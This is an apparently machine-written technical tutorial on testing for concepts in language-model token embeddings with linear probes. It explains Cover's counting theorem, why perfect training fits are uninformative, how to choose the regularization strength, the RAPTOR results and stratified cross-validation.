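# Testing for a concept in token embeddings with a small word list: regularization, permutation tests and random baselines

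## Testing for a concept in a token embedding matrix, and why a perfect fit proves nothing

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The language model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The token embedding matrix is the table of these vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. To test whether the matrix encodes a concept, such as anger or family, researchers can train a linear classifier on the vectors of a few hundred labelled words and check how well it sorts words left out of the training.

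The test takes little work, since it needs only the embedding matrix and two word lists, but its result is easy to misread. The embedding vectors are long enough that a linear classifier can reproduce almost any labelling of a short word list, including a meaningless one. Perfect accuracy on the training words is therefore not evidence that the matrix encodes the concept.

### The two tables, and how a word gets its vector

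*Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a philosophical analysis of how language models pick up structure from text, describes the embedding matrix as a trainable look-up table whose size is the vocabulary size times the embedding dimension. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as a V × d matrix, where row v is the vector of token v. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the table holds about 410 million numbers.

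A token has the same row in the embedding matrix wherever it appears. "Bank" has one vector for both rivers and money, and that vector doesn't encode the token's position in the sentence. Context enters only in later layers. A test on the matrix therefore tests what the model stores about a token in isolation, which is much less than what it may compute about that token in a sentence.

To predict the next token, a language model computes a final vector from the text so far and takes its inner product with every row of an output matrix (the "unembedding"). The larger a row's product, the more probable its token. Some models use the same matrix for input and output. Others train two separate matrices, which can encode different things, so a result from one may not hold for the other. The input row for "nurse" gives the later layers information about a token that has just occurred, while the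 output row needs a large inner product with the final vector when "nurse" is about to occur.

Common words usually have their own token, but a tokenizer might split a rarer word such as "grandmotherly" into "grand", "mother" and "ly", giving it three rows instead of one. The simplest remedy is to average the rows, but the average resembles the vectors of other words built from the same pieces, so the classifier may partly be picking up spelling. Keeping only single-token words avoids this problem but shrinks the list. Many tokenizers also have separate tokens for a word with a capital letter or a leading space, so whoever runs the test has to choose one form and use it for both lists.

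### A concept as a list of words

*On the Learnability of Concepts* (Sutton and Cristianini, 2020) turns "the matrix encodes anger" into a testable claim. It defines a concept extensionally, as the list of its members, so any subset of the vocabulary is a concept. A concept is *learnable* if an algorithm trained on a random part of the list can recognise the remaining members. "Tuesday, gravel, seven, although" is a concept by this definition, but nobody expects it to be learnable. The test for anger is therefore whether an algorithm trained on some of the anger words can recognise the rest.

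They tried it on ten lists of 54 to 908 words from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a long-running project in which psychologists compile and vet words for categories like positive emotion, work, family and health. For each list, they trained a classifier on half of the words plus an equal number of words from the rest of the vocabulary, then tested it on the other half plus a fresh set of outside words. They repeated this 1,000 times with new random halves. On GloVe, an older algorithm that produces one vector per word from co-occurrence statistics, average accuracy on the unseen words ranged from 88% to 94% across the lists.

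The same design works on the token embedding matrix of a language model. The ingredients are a concept word list, a list of comparison words that do not belong to the concept, and a concept classifier. For a word with vector x, the classifier computes

sign(w·x + b)

where w is a list of d weights, w·x is the inner product w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and b is a single number called the intercept. A positive result puts the word in the concept and a negative one puts it outside. The points where w·x + b equals zero form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional version of a line in the plane, and training amounts to finding values of w and b that leave the concept words on one side and the comparison words on the other. If some hyperplane does this without error, the two sets of points are linearly separable. Interpretability researchers also call such a classifier a linear probe; *What are They Thinking?*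 (2026), for example, trains one probe per concept at every layer of a language model.

### Four ways to score the classifier

Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the words the classifier trained on, and held-out accuracy is the share on other words. The two can differ greatly.

Plain accuracy is misleading when the word lists differ in length. With 150 concept words and 1,350 comparison words, a classifier that labels every word a comparison word is right 90% of the time without having learned anything about the concept. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracies on the two classes. This classifier gets 0% on the concept words and 100% on the comparison words, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is chance level regardless of the class sizes.

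The two class accuracies are worth checking as well as their mean. In Sutton and Cristianini's experiments with word2vec, another older embedding algorithm, the classifier for the list of emotion words recognised 94.7% of the unseen list members but also wrongly accepted 17.7% of the outside words. The balanced accuracy is (94.7 + 82.3) / 2 = 88.5%, which doesn't show that the classifier erred mostly by accepting outside words.

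The fourth score, AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen concept word gets a higher value of w·x + b than a randomly chosen comparison word, with ties counting half. With 30 held-out words of each kind there are 900 pairs, and an AUC of 0.95 means 855 of them are in the right order. Adding a constant to every score can ruin accuracy, since all the words may end up on the same side of zero, but it doesn't change AUC. This is one reason AUC often looks better than accuracy. On the GloVe vectors, the ten lists had AUCs between 0.950 and 0.979, while the same classifiers got 88% to 94% of the words right.

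### The running example

The running example has 150 concept words and 150 comparison words, each with a vector of 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with around eight billion parameters. The classifier has 4,096 weights and an intercept, so it has 4,097 adjustable numbers to fit 300 labels. For held-out tests, the 300 words are split into five folds of 60, so each classifier trains on 240 words and is tested on the other 60. All figures for this example are calculated from formulas, not measured in an experiment.

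*Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) mentions a common heuristic that linear regression should have at least three training examples per dimension. Here that would mean 12,288 words. No concept has that many good words, so a test of this kind always has too few examples by this standard. A theorem from 1965 lets us calculate exactly how serious the problem is.

### Cover's counting theorem

Take N points in d dimensions. Each point can belong to either class, so there are 2^N ways to label them. How many of these labellings can a hyperplane through the origin reproduce without error? The information theorist Thomas Cover published the answer in June 1965, a year after a doctoral thesis on linear threshold devices, according to Stanford University's *Publications of Thomas M. Cover*. The number is

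C(N, d) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} binom(N−1, k)

where binom(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N−1 and counts as zero when k is larger than N−1. The formula holds if the points are in general position, meaning that every subset of d or fewer of them is linearly independent: no vector in such a subset is a weighted sum of the others. Nothing else about the points matters. They can sit in tight clusters or be spread evenly, and the count is the same.

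The mathematics is older than its use in pattern recognition. In *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, submitted in 1966, Cover and Efron trace the result to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli, and its two- and three-dimensional cases to Jakob Steiner in 1826. These geometers were counting the regions into which N hyperplanes through the origin cut a space. The same count applies to classifiers because each word's vector defines one such hyperplane in the space of possible weight vectors w, separating the w that put the word in the concept from those that put it outside. All the weight vectors within one region therefore produce the same labelling, and different regions produce different labellings, so the number of regions equals the number of achievable labellings.

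*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a one-page proof that adds one point at a time. It starts with N points and a labelling that some hyperplane achieves, then adds a new point, which leaves two possibilities.

- Some hyperplane that achieves the old labelling also passes exactly through the new point. Tilting it very slightly one way or the other puts the new point in either class without disturbing the rest, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones.
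- No such hyperplane exists. Then the new point is stuck on one side, and the old labelling gives rise to only one.

Every old labelling therefore counts once, and those of the first kind count once more. Forcing a hyperplane to pass through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the labellings of the first kind are just those that a classifier could achieve on N points in d−1 dimensions. This gives the recursion

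C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) gives the starting values C(1, d) = 2, because a single point can take either label, and C(N, 0) = 0. In the table below, each entry from the second row on is the sum of the entry above it and the entry to the left of that one.

| N | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | all labellings, 2^N |
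|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 64 |

When N is at most d, the sum runs over all the binomial coefficients binom(N−1, k), which add up to 2^(N−1). Doubling gives 2^N, so a hyperplane can reproduce every labelling. Linear algebra also shows this without the theorem. If the N vectors are linearly independent, the N equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ have a solution for any choice of the yᵢ, so some w gives every word in one class a score of exactly +1 and every word in the other exactly −1.

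When **N = 2d**, exactly half of all labellings are separable. The 2d binomial coefficients, binom(2d−1, 0) to binom(2d−1, 2d−1), read the same forwards and backwards, so the first d of them make up half of the total. The table includes two examples: 8 of 16 labellings for four points in two dimensions, and 32 of 64 for six points in three. In high dimensions the share drops sharply around this point. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, restate the limit: as d grows, the probability that a random labelling is separable approaches one if N stays below 2d by any fixed proportion, and zero if N stays above 2d by any fixed proportion. At d = 4,096 the halfway point is 8,192 words. Under the normal approximation that Orhan gives, about 98% of labellings are separable for 8,000 words and about 1% for 8,400.

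In the running example, N = 300 and d = 4,096, so N is far below the point where some labellings stop being separable, and all 2^300 of them (about 2 × 10^90) are separable. Even if each class must contain 150 words, there are still about 9 × 10^88 ways to divide the list, and a linear classifier can fit every one of them as perfectly as it fits the division into concept and comparison words. Each division also has many perfect fits, because requiring a score of exactly +1 or −1 for every word gives 300 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which leaves a 3,796-dimensional family of weight vectors.

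The theorem concerns hyperplanes through the origin, whereas the concept classifier has an intercept. Reed and Marks give the standard trick, which is to append a 1 to every word's vector and b to the weights. The inner product of the longer vectors is w·x + b, so the hyperplane passes through the origin in d + 1 dimensions. With this extra dimension, all labellings of up to 4,097 words are separable, and the halfway point moves to 8,194. In the table, lines through the origin achieve 6 of the 8 labellings of three points in a plane, and lines that may pass anywhere achieve all 8. With a fourth point, the count is 14 of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that give diagonally opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

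### Whether real words meet the condition

Word vectors are not random points, so they may not be in general position. When they aren't, fewer labellings are separable, and according to *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026), the exact number is harder to determine.

For the running example, though, the condition is easy to meet. With fewer points than dimensions, it only requires the 300 vectors to be linearly independent, which anyone with the table can check by computing the rank of the 300 × 4,096 matrix of word vectors. The condition fails if two entries have the same vector, because they can never get different labels. It can also fail when word vectors are averages of token vectors. If the list contains "fire", "works" and "fireworks", and the tokenizer splits the last word into the other two, then the vector of "fireworks" is the mean of the other two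 vectors, and its score is the mean of their scores. No hyperplane can then put "fire" and "works" on one side and "fireworks" on the other. A few such cases rule out some of the 2^300 labellings but don't change the overall conclusion.

A perfect fit is still uninformative when related words must share a label. Rotondo and colleagues extended Cover's count to pairs of points that must share a label, as "uncle" and "uncles" would in any sensible concept. Every labelling of the pairs is still achievable as long as there are at most half as many pairs as dimensions. That limit is 2,048 pairs here, and the example can contain at most 150.

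Whether a perfect fit is informative depends on the number of dimensions. Sutton and Cristianini used 300-dimensional vectors when they compared embedding algorithms under equal conditions. With that many dimensions and an intercept, half of all labellings of 602 words are separable. Their longest list gave training sets of 908 words, and at that size practically no random labelling is separable, so a perfect fit to the training words would have been evidence that the vectors encoded the concept. With 4,096-dimensional vectors, a classifier can fit every labelling of the same words. Intuitions from older work on word embeddings can therefore be wrong for the embedding matrices of current language models, even when the word lists are the same.

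### Fitting is free, predicting is not

Suppose we label each of the 300 words by tossing a coin, train the classifier on 240 of them and test it on the other 60. The classifier will always get all 240 training words right, because 240 is less than 4,097. The coin tosses for the 60 test words are unrelated to the vectors and to the other 240 tosses, so each test answer has a one-half probability of being correct. The expected test score is therefore 30 out of 60, whatever the fitting method, though a single run may score above or below that by chance.

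Training accuracy is 100% for both real concept labels and random ones, so it provides no evidence about whether the matrix encodes the concept. Held-out accuracy can provide evidence, because its expected value is 50% for random labels but can be higher for a real concept.

Cover's theorem also implies that fitting the training words perfectly does not determine how a new word is classified. Adding one new word to the 240 training words gives 241 points, still far fewer than 4,097, so every labelling of them is separable. For any new word, therefore, one hyperplane fits the training words perfectly and puts the new word in the concept, and another fits them just as perfectly and leaves it out. Häberle and Bölcskei note that Cover studied this ambiguity too, and that training points can start to settle the label of a new point only at around N = 2d, which is far more than a few hundred words.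 If a concept classifier does well on held-out words, the requirement that it fit its training words cannot be the reason.

### Forty-eight prompts and four perfect scores

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports an example of this regime in a real model. Frank studied how language models handle topics that are politically sensitive in China. He wrote 24 prompts on subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet, paired each with a control prompt on a comparable but uncontroversial subject, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. He used hidden states, the vectors that the model's layers compute, taken at the last token of each prompt, rather than vectors from the embedding matrix. The geometry is still the same. For Qwen3-8B, there are 48 points in 4,096 dimensions, or about 0.012 points per dimension, compared with 0.073 in the running example.

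Frank's classifier scored 100% on its training prompts at every layer he examined, in all nine models. This is weak evidence that the models encode political sensitivity, because he got the same result when he trained the same kind of classifier on three pairs of topics unrelated to politics, with eight prompts per topic: food against technology, science against history, and geography against music. All three classifiers scored 100% at all twelve layers he tried in Qwen3-8B, and at sixteen layers in Microsoft's Phi-4, which he used as a Western control.

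He concluded that training accuracy cannot diagnose anything in this regime, and that evidence is too weak if it would equally support the claim that a model has a dedicated food detector. He thinks most published probe studies stop at this point. He proposes grading claims by the strength of their evidence. The weakest grade is separability of the training examples, followed by success on held-out categories, then experiments that remove the direction w from the model's computation and observe how its behaviour changes, and finally an analysis of how the model fails without that direction.

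The topic pairs are a slightly awkward control because food and technology are real categories that a model may well distinguish. The 100% scores therefore don't by themselves show whether the classifier can fit anything or the model encodes all of these distinctions. Each pair also had only 16 prompts, which made it even easier to fit than the political set. In a stricter test, Frank made the labels meaningless by shuffling the political and control labels at random. The classifier still reached 100% on its training prompts from the third layer of Qwen3-8B onward, as expected from Cover's theorem, but it scored about 50% in cross-validation, where each prompt is held out of training in turn and used for testing. With the true labels, cross-validation scores ranged from 73% to 100% across eight models.

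When he trained a classifier on five sensitive topics and tested it on the sixth, the eight models scored between 93.8% and 100%, each at its best layer. These figures are rough because each held-out set had only two to eight prompts, so one mistake lowers a fold's score by 12.5 to 50 percentage points. He also picked the best layer after seeing the results. The held-out scores are still a different kind of evidence from the perfect training scores, because meaningless labels do not produce them.

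### How a classifier can generalise at all

Countless hyperplanes fit the training words perfectly and disagree about every new word, yet held-out accuracy can still rise above chance because the usual fitting methods do not pick a hyperplane at random from the 3,797-dimensional family of exact solutions. They build w as a weighted sum of the training vectors, with mostly positive weights on concept words and mostly negative weights on comparison words. The score of a new word is then, apart from the intercept, a weighted sum of its inner products with the training words.

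If the concept words share a direction in the embedding space, a new member of the concept will have larger inner products with the old members than with the comparison words, so its score will tend to be positive. With coin-toss labels there is no such tendency, because the words that enter the score with a positive sign are an arbitrary mixture. The classifier can still fit the training words perfectly by using their individual peculiarities, but these don't help it classify other words. A classifier trained on real concept words can use both the shared direction and these peculiarities, and the balance depends partly on how heavily the fitting method penalises large weights.

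## Choosing the regularization strength

The usual concept classifier is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty strength, λ, largely determines which of the many possible weight vectors training selects. A good choice of λ can raise held-out accuracy by several percentage points, but it cannot show that the embedding matrix encodes the concept, because even a heavily penalised classifier can fit meaningless labels.

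### What λ and C do

Logistic regression converts a word's score, w·x + b, into a probability that the word belongs to the concept. A score of zero gives 50%, and large positive scores approach 100%. If y is +1 for concept words and −1 for comparison words, L2-penalised logistic regression finds the w and b that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

over the n training words. The logarithm is the loss for one word. It is close to zero when the word has a large score on the correct side, 0.69 when the score is zero, and roughly proportional to the size of the score when the word is far on the wrong side. The second term penalises the squared length of w, ‖w‖² = w₁² + … + w_d². The intercept b carries no penalty.

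The Python library scikit-learn weights the losses instead of the penalty, minimising ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of the losses. Dividing by nC gives the objective above with λ = 1/(nC), so a large C means a weak penalty. For 240 training words, the default C = 1 corresponds to λ ≈ 0.004.

### Without a penalty, the weights grow forever

If some w and b put every training word on the correct side, which is always possible in the running example, doubling both leaves every classification unchanged but doubles every score, so every loss falls. A word on the correct side has a loss of 0.313 at a score of 1, 0.127 at a score of 2, and 0.00005 at a score of 10. As w and b are scaled up, the total loss approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite w minimises it. Without a penalty, a solver stops at its tolerance or iteration limit, and the length of w depends on when it stops.

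Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss makes the direction of w converge to the maximum-margin direction, even though its length keeps growing. The margin is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training word, and the maximum-margin hyperplane is the separating hyperplane with the largest margin. Equivalently, it has the shortest w for which every training word scores at least 1 on the correct side.

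Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training vectors to w. A word's weight in this sum falls exponentially as its score grows, so in the long run only the words closest to the hyperplane contribute. Their vectors are the support vectors, and the maximum-margin solution is a weighted sum of these vectors alone. However, w turns toward this solution extremely slowly. After t steps, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the error in direction falls only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the error in direction. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) found in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, with a fixed step size, 1/log t is the best rate for the direction in the large family of loss functions they studied.

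The result is specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam, a variant that adapts its step sizes, can converge to a different direction. They also point out that appending a 1 to every vector to handle the intercept gives the solution with the shortest combined vector (w, b), which is not quite the standard maximum-margin hyperplane.

A small penalty is a more convenient way to approximate the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Rosset and others showing that the direction of the penalised solution tends to the maximum-margin direction as λ goes to zero. Any λ above zero gives one finite solution, which a solver can reach without depending on a stopping rule.

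### A very strong penalty compares the class means

At the minimum, the derivative of the objective with respect to w is zero, which gives

λw = (1/n) Σ yᵢ rᵢ xᵢ

where rᵢ is the probability that the fitted classifier assigns to the wrong label for word i. When λ is very large, w must be tiny, so all words get nearly the same score. If the two lists are equally long, that score is close to zero and every rᵢ is close to one half. The equation then reduces to

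w ≈ (m₊ − m₋) / (4λ)

where m₊ is the mean vector of the concept words and m₋ that of the comparison words. The intercept puts the hyperplane halfway between the two means, so the classifier assigns a new word to the nearer mean.

λ controls how evenly the training words contribute to the direction. Under a strong penalty they all count about equally, and as the penalty weakens, the words that are hardest to classify come to count most. When the two lists are the same size, λ affects the direction only because real word vectors overlap and differ in length. If the vectors were perpendicular to each other and all the same length, very strong and very weak penalties would give the same direction.

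When the lists differ in length, a very strong penalty still turns w towards the difference of the means, but the intercept brings all scores close to log(n₊/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of concept and comparison words. The classifier then puts every word in the larger class, and balanced accuracy drops to 50%. AUC can stay high because the scores can still rank concept words above comparison words.

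### The classifier can use at most 240 directions

The w that minimises the penalised objective is a weighted sum of the training vectors. If it had a component perpendicular to all of them, removing that component would shorten w without changing any training score, which would lower the objective. Gradient descent that starts from zero also produces a weighted sum of the training vectors, because every step adds one.

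The 240 training vectors span at most 240 of the 4,096 dimensions, or 239 after centring. Whatever a new word's vector contains in the remaining 3,856 or so has no effect on the classifier's output. The classifier can still fit any labelling of the training words, but w can capture only the part of a concept direction that lies inside the span. *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models* (2012) makes the corresponding point for ridge regression (linear regression with the same penalty), which estimates the projection of the true coefficients onto the span of the data, not the coefficients themselves. A direction unrelated to the training words would have, on average, only 6% of its squared length inside the span. A real concept direction should have more, because the concept words themselves point partly along it.

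### Centring and scaling come first

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the vectors. If we multiply every vector by 10, a w one-tenth as long gives the same scores. Its squared length is 100 times smaller, so λ must be 100 times larger to have the same effect. If the coordinates in an embedding matrix have a standard deviation of 0.02, the default C = 1 on the raw vectors is equivalent to C = 0.0004 on vectors rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. When two models are compared at the default setting, the penalty may therefore be strong for one and weak for the other.

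Rescaling each coordinate by its own standard deviation stops a few high-variance coordinates from dominating the fit, but it also inflates coordinates that hardly vary, which may contain mostly noise. Dividing all coordinates by one common number preserves the relative spread of the data in different directions, and is preferable if the concept probably lies along directions in which words vary a lot. With either method, the means and standard deviations must come from the training words only.

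Centring (subtracting the mean training vector from every vector) does not change the exact solution when the intercept is unpenalised, but it can when the solver penalises the intercept. It also helps most solvers converge.

### The grid of values

Because useful values of λ can differ by factors of thousands, the grid should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For standardised vectors, C from 0.0001 to 100 is a reasonable range. One value per power of ten gives seven candidates, which is usually a fine enough grid for a few hundred words. With 60 held-out words, one word changes the accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, so neighbouring values will often tie. The stronger penalty is a sensible choice in a tie because it gives a more stable w. If the best value is at either end of the grid, the range may be too narrow, or the best classifier may be one of the two limits.

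### Alternatives to penalised logistic regression

A **ridge classifier** treats the labels +1 and −1 as numbers and fits them by ridge regression. It has an explicit solution, and a single matrix decomposition is enough to compute it for every λ in the grid. As λ goes to zero, the solution tends to the shortest w that gives every training word a score equal to its label. As λ goes to infinity, the direction of w again tends to the difference of the class means.

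Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies the difference between the class means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. With 240 words in 4,096 dimensions, that matrix has no inverse, so **shrinkage LDA** first blends it with a multiple of the identity matrix. Existing formulas estimate the amount of blending from the training vectors, which avoids a grid search. For two classes, shrinkage LDA gives the same direction as a ridge classifier with a matching λ, so the choice between them matters little.

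An **L1 penalty** replaces the squared length of w with the sum of the absolute weights. As *Regularized estimation of large-scale gene association networks using graphical Gaussian models* (2009) explains, this sets many weights to exactly zero, which is useful if a few coordinates carry the concept. But a concept in an embedding matrix may well lie along a direction that mixes thousands of coordinates, and an L1 penalty suits that case poorly. The span argument also fails for an L1 penalty, because setting coordinates to zero can take w out of the span of the training vectors.

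**Principal component analysis** (PCA) finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. The classifier uses only the first k of them, which directly limits its capacity. With 50 components and an intercept, Cover's halfway point is 102 words, so a classifier can fit practically no random labelling of 240 words, and a perfect training score becomes informative again. However, PCA may discard the direction in which the concept lies.

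The components don't have to come from the labelled words. *What are They Thinking?* computed them from template sentences written without any particular concept in mind, and its probes for ambition, envy and two other concepts stayed accurate with fewer than 80 parameters. For a test on words, the components can be computed from the rest of the embedding matrix.

### RAPTOR: how much tuning is worth

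Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, measured what a well-chosen λ adds. They trained probes on the hidden states of six language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using six sets of labelled texts on subjects such as sentiment, sarcasm and factual truth. RAPTOR itself is an L2-penalised logistic regression with a fixed procedure for choosing λ:

1. Split the examples into about 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing.
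2. Standardise each coordinate with the training examples' means and standard deviations.
3. Try 100 values of λ, equivalent to C from 0.0001 to 100, starting with the strongest penalty.
4. Keep the value with the highest validation accuracy. A weaker penalty has to beat the current best outright, so ties go to the stronger one.
5. Refit on the training and validation examples together, with λ reduced in proportion to the larger number of examples, which keeps C the same.

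They compared it with the same regression at a fixed C = 1, a classifier based on the difference of the class means, and two more elaborate methods, xRFM and GCS. xRFM is nonlinear, and GCS models a concept as a distribution over directions. The table gives test accuracy averaged over all models and datasets.

| Probe | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| xRFM | 86.4% | 81.9% |
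| GCS | 84.9% | 78.5% |
| Logistic regression, C = 1 | 83.6% | 78.3% |
| Difference of means | 82.7% | 74.7% |

Tuning λ therefore raised the score by about three percentage points over the default, enough to match a nonlinear method. The gain varied widely. On hate speech with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, C = 1 scored 68.3% at the best layer, the difference of means 70.2% and RAPTOR 75.9%, so the best setting was well inside the range. On statements about cities, all three methods scored about 99%. The comparison with the difference of means doesn't isolate the effect of λ, because that baseline used raw coordinates and the other two methods used standardised ones.

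RAPTOR's lead over xRFM also depended on the data split. On a dataset of factual statements, it led by 1.9 points at the best layer, but the lead disappeared when the researchers kept all statements about the same subject in the same part of the split.

Weak penalties also made w less stable. Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times, dropping a random fifth of the training data each time, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions (1 means identical). The median was 0.81 with C = 1, 0.90 with RAPTOR and 0.99 with the difference of means. The difference of means was the most stable but the least accurate, so stability alone is a bad reason to prefer a strong penalty.

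In an idealised model where the data are Gaussian and a true direction exists, the fitted w has a part along the true direction and a perpendicular part that is noise. Accuracy depends on the ratio between the two, and λ affects accuracy by changing that ratio.

Gao and colleagues also checked how often their training data were linearly separable by fitting a linear support vector machine with very weak penalties at 28 layers for each of the six datasets. It reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. Some runs stopped before converging, so they treat the count as a diagnostic rather than proof, and the other 16 cases may include separable ones. The result does confirm that unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution in most of the cases they examined.

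### When a weak penalty does no harm

It seems obvious that a classifier with far more dimensions than examples needs a substantial penalty. For ridge regression, this is only sometimes true, and the reason has to do with how the penalty treats different directions. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, give the standard formula. Along the jth principal direction of the data, where the training vectors have a total squared length of σⱼ², ridge regression multiplies the signal by

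σⱼ² / (σⱼ² + λ)

Here λ scales the penalty added to the sum of the squared errors, not to their average. With λ = 10, a direction with σⱼ² = 100 keeps 91% of its signal and one with σⱼ² = 1 keeps 9%. Ridge is thus a gradual version of PCA, which keeps or drops each direction entirely. The best λ depends on the noise in the labels and on which directions carry the signal.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) showed in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that when the data vary equally in all directions, a well-chosen positive λ always gives lower error than the limit as λ goes to zero. That limit gives the lowest error when the data and the signal both lie close to a low-dimensional subspace and dimensions greatly outnumber samples. They also proved that cross-validation finds the best λ when the dataset is large enough.

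Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, observed the second case in real measurements. They predicted ten blood and tissue values in 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, they found a clear best λ above zero. With all the genes, the smallest λ they tried was best for five of the ten values and nearly as good as the best for four others.

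Their explanation is that the many directions with little variance already act as a penalty. They proved that adding q random predictors, each with variance λ/q, and then taking the shortest perfect fit gives the same result as a ridge penalty of λ when q is large. By this reasoning, 4,000 noise directions with variance v provide a penalty of about 4,000v before any explicit penalty is added. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) similarly concludes that the best explicit penalty is the one that would be best for the informative predictors alone, minus the penalty the noise already provides.

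This difference can be negative. In a simulation by Kobak and colleagues with 64 samples and 1,000 correlated predictors, the best λ was −150, which undoes part of the excess shrinkage. With 1,000 uncorrelated predictors, it was +100. Logistic regression cannot use a negative λ, because the objective would fall without limit as w grows.

The running example has about 17 dimensions per training word, more than the roughly nine predictors per sample at which the best λ turned negative in the simulation. A weak penalty may therefore do no harm in the word test if the concept lies along directions in which word vectors vary a lot. But the theory concerns squared error, and RAPTOR's three-point gain over C = 1 shows that this condition can't be taken for granted. An easy check is to plot held-out accuracy against λ and see whether the curve is flat where the penalty is weak.

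A weak penalty is clearly dangerous when the number of predictors is close to the number of samples. In the same simulation, the error of the unpenalised fit rose sharply in that case. Reducing the vectors to about 240 components computed from other words, and then fitting 240 training words by least squares without a penalty, creates the same problem.

### Reading the training and held-out scores

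When the penalty is too weak, training accuracy is 100% and held-out accuracy is lower than at some larger λ. Comparing held-out accuracy across values of λ can reveal this problem, but a gap between training and held-out accuracy isn't enough to show it. Other symptoms are convergence warnings and a w that changes a lot from fold to fold.

When the penalty is too strong, training and held-out accuracy usually fall, and all the predicted probabilities are close to 50%. If the two word lists are the same length, held-out accuracy levels off at the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the difference between the lists' mean embeddings, which can be well above chance. A flat curve at the strong end therefore shows only that the classifier has been reduced to comparing means.

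A strong penalty does not prevent the classifier from fitting noise. For example, if 240 words have random Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions and labels chosen by coin toss, the strongest possible penalty amounts to assigning each word to the nearer class mean. Each training word is part of its own class mean, which pulls its score towards the correct side. Its inner product with itself is about 4,096, while the other 239 words add a random total with a standard deviation of about 990. The classifier gets a training word wrong only when that total is more than four standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens for fewer than one word in 50,000. If the same variance were concentrated in 100 directions, training accuracy would still be about 74%.

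The choice of λ does not change the 50% accuracy expected on new words with coin-toss labels. A penalty can help the classifier find a concept that is present, but a good held-out score needs the same scrutiny whether λ is large or small. Trying several values adds a source of error if the same words are used to choose λ and to report the result, because the best of seven held-out scores tends to be above 50% by luck alone.

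## Cross-validation with a few hundred words

Cross-validation holds out each part of the word list in turn, so every word is tested once. With only 300 words, some small mistakes in the procedure produce accuracies above 80% for meaningless labels, and others produce accuracies near zero.

### Five stratified folds

For the running example, the procedure is:

1. Shuffle the 150 concept words and deal them into five groups of 30. Do the same with the comparison words.
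2. Combine one group of each kind into a fold of 60 words. Such folds are called stratified, because each has the same class proportions as the whole list.
3. Hold out the first fold. Compute the means and standard deviations for scaling from the other 240 words, fit the classifier to those words, and classify the 60 held-out words.
4. Do the same for the other four folds, starting the fit from scratch each time.
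5. Pool the 300 predictions and count the correct ones.

Because the folds are the same size, the pooled accuracy is the mean of the five fold accuracies. For AUC, it is safer to compute the value within each fold and average the five, because the classifiers can have different intercepts and scales. A score of 0.8 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

Shuffling the words before splitting them into folds matters because people often sort word lists alphabetically or by theme. If the last 30 words of an anger list are all about violence, an unshuffled last fold tests whether a classifier trained on other anger words can recognise words for violence. That test is harder and sometimes more interesting, but researchers should choose it deliberately.

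The five folds produce five classifiers, and the pooled score doesn't describe any one of them. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the model fitted to the data at hand. The average is more useful for a concept test because the question is about the embedding matrix, not one particular w. If a later experiment needs a w, it should come from a fit to all 300 words.

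### Single splits, repeats and leave-one-out

| Scheme | Training words | Predictions | Fits per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | 240 | 60 | 1 |
| Five folds | 240 | 300 | 5 |
| Five folds, repeated 20 times | 240 | 6,000, on the same 300 words | 100 |
| Leave-one-out | 299 | 300 | 300 |

Five-fold cross-validation tests the classifier on all 300 words in a list, instead of only the 60 held out by a single split. If the true accuracy is 75%, the score on 60 words has a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for 300 independent predictions. The predictions in cross-validation are not quite independent, so the real gain is smaller, but fitting a linear classifier five times takes so little time that cross-validation is almost always worth using.

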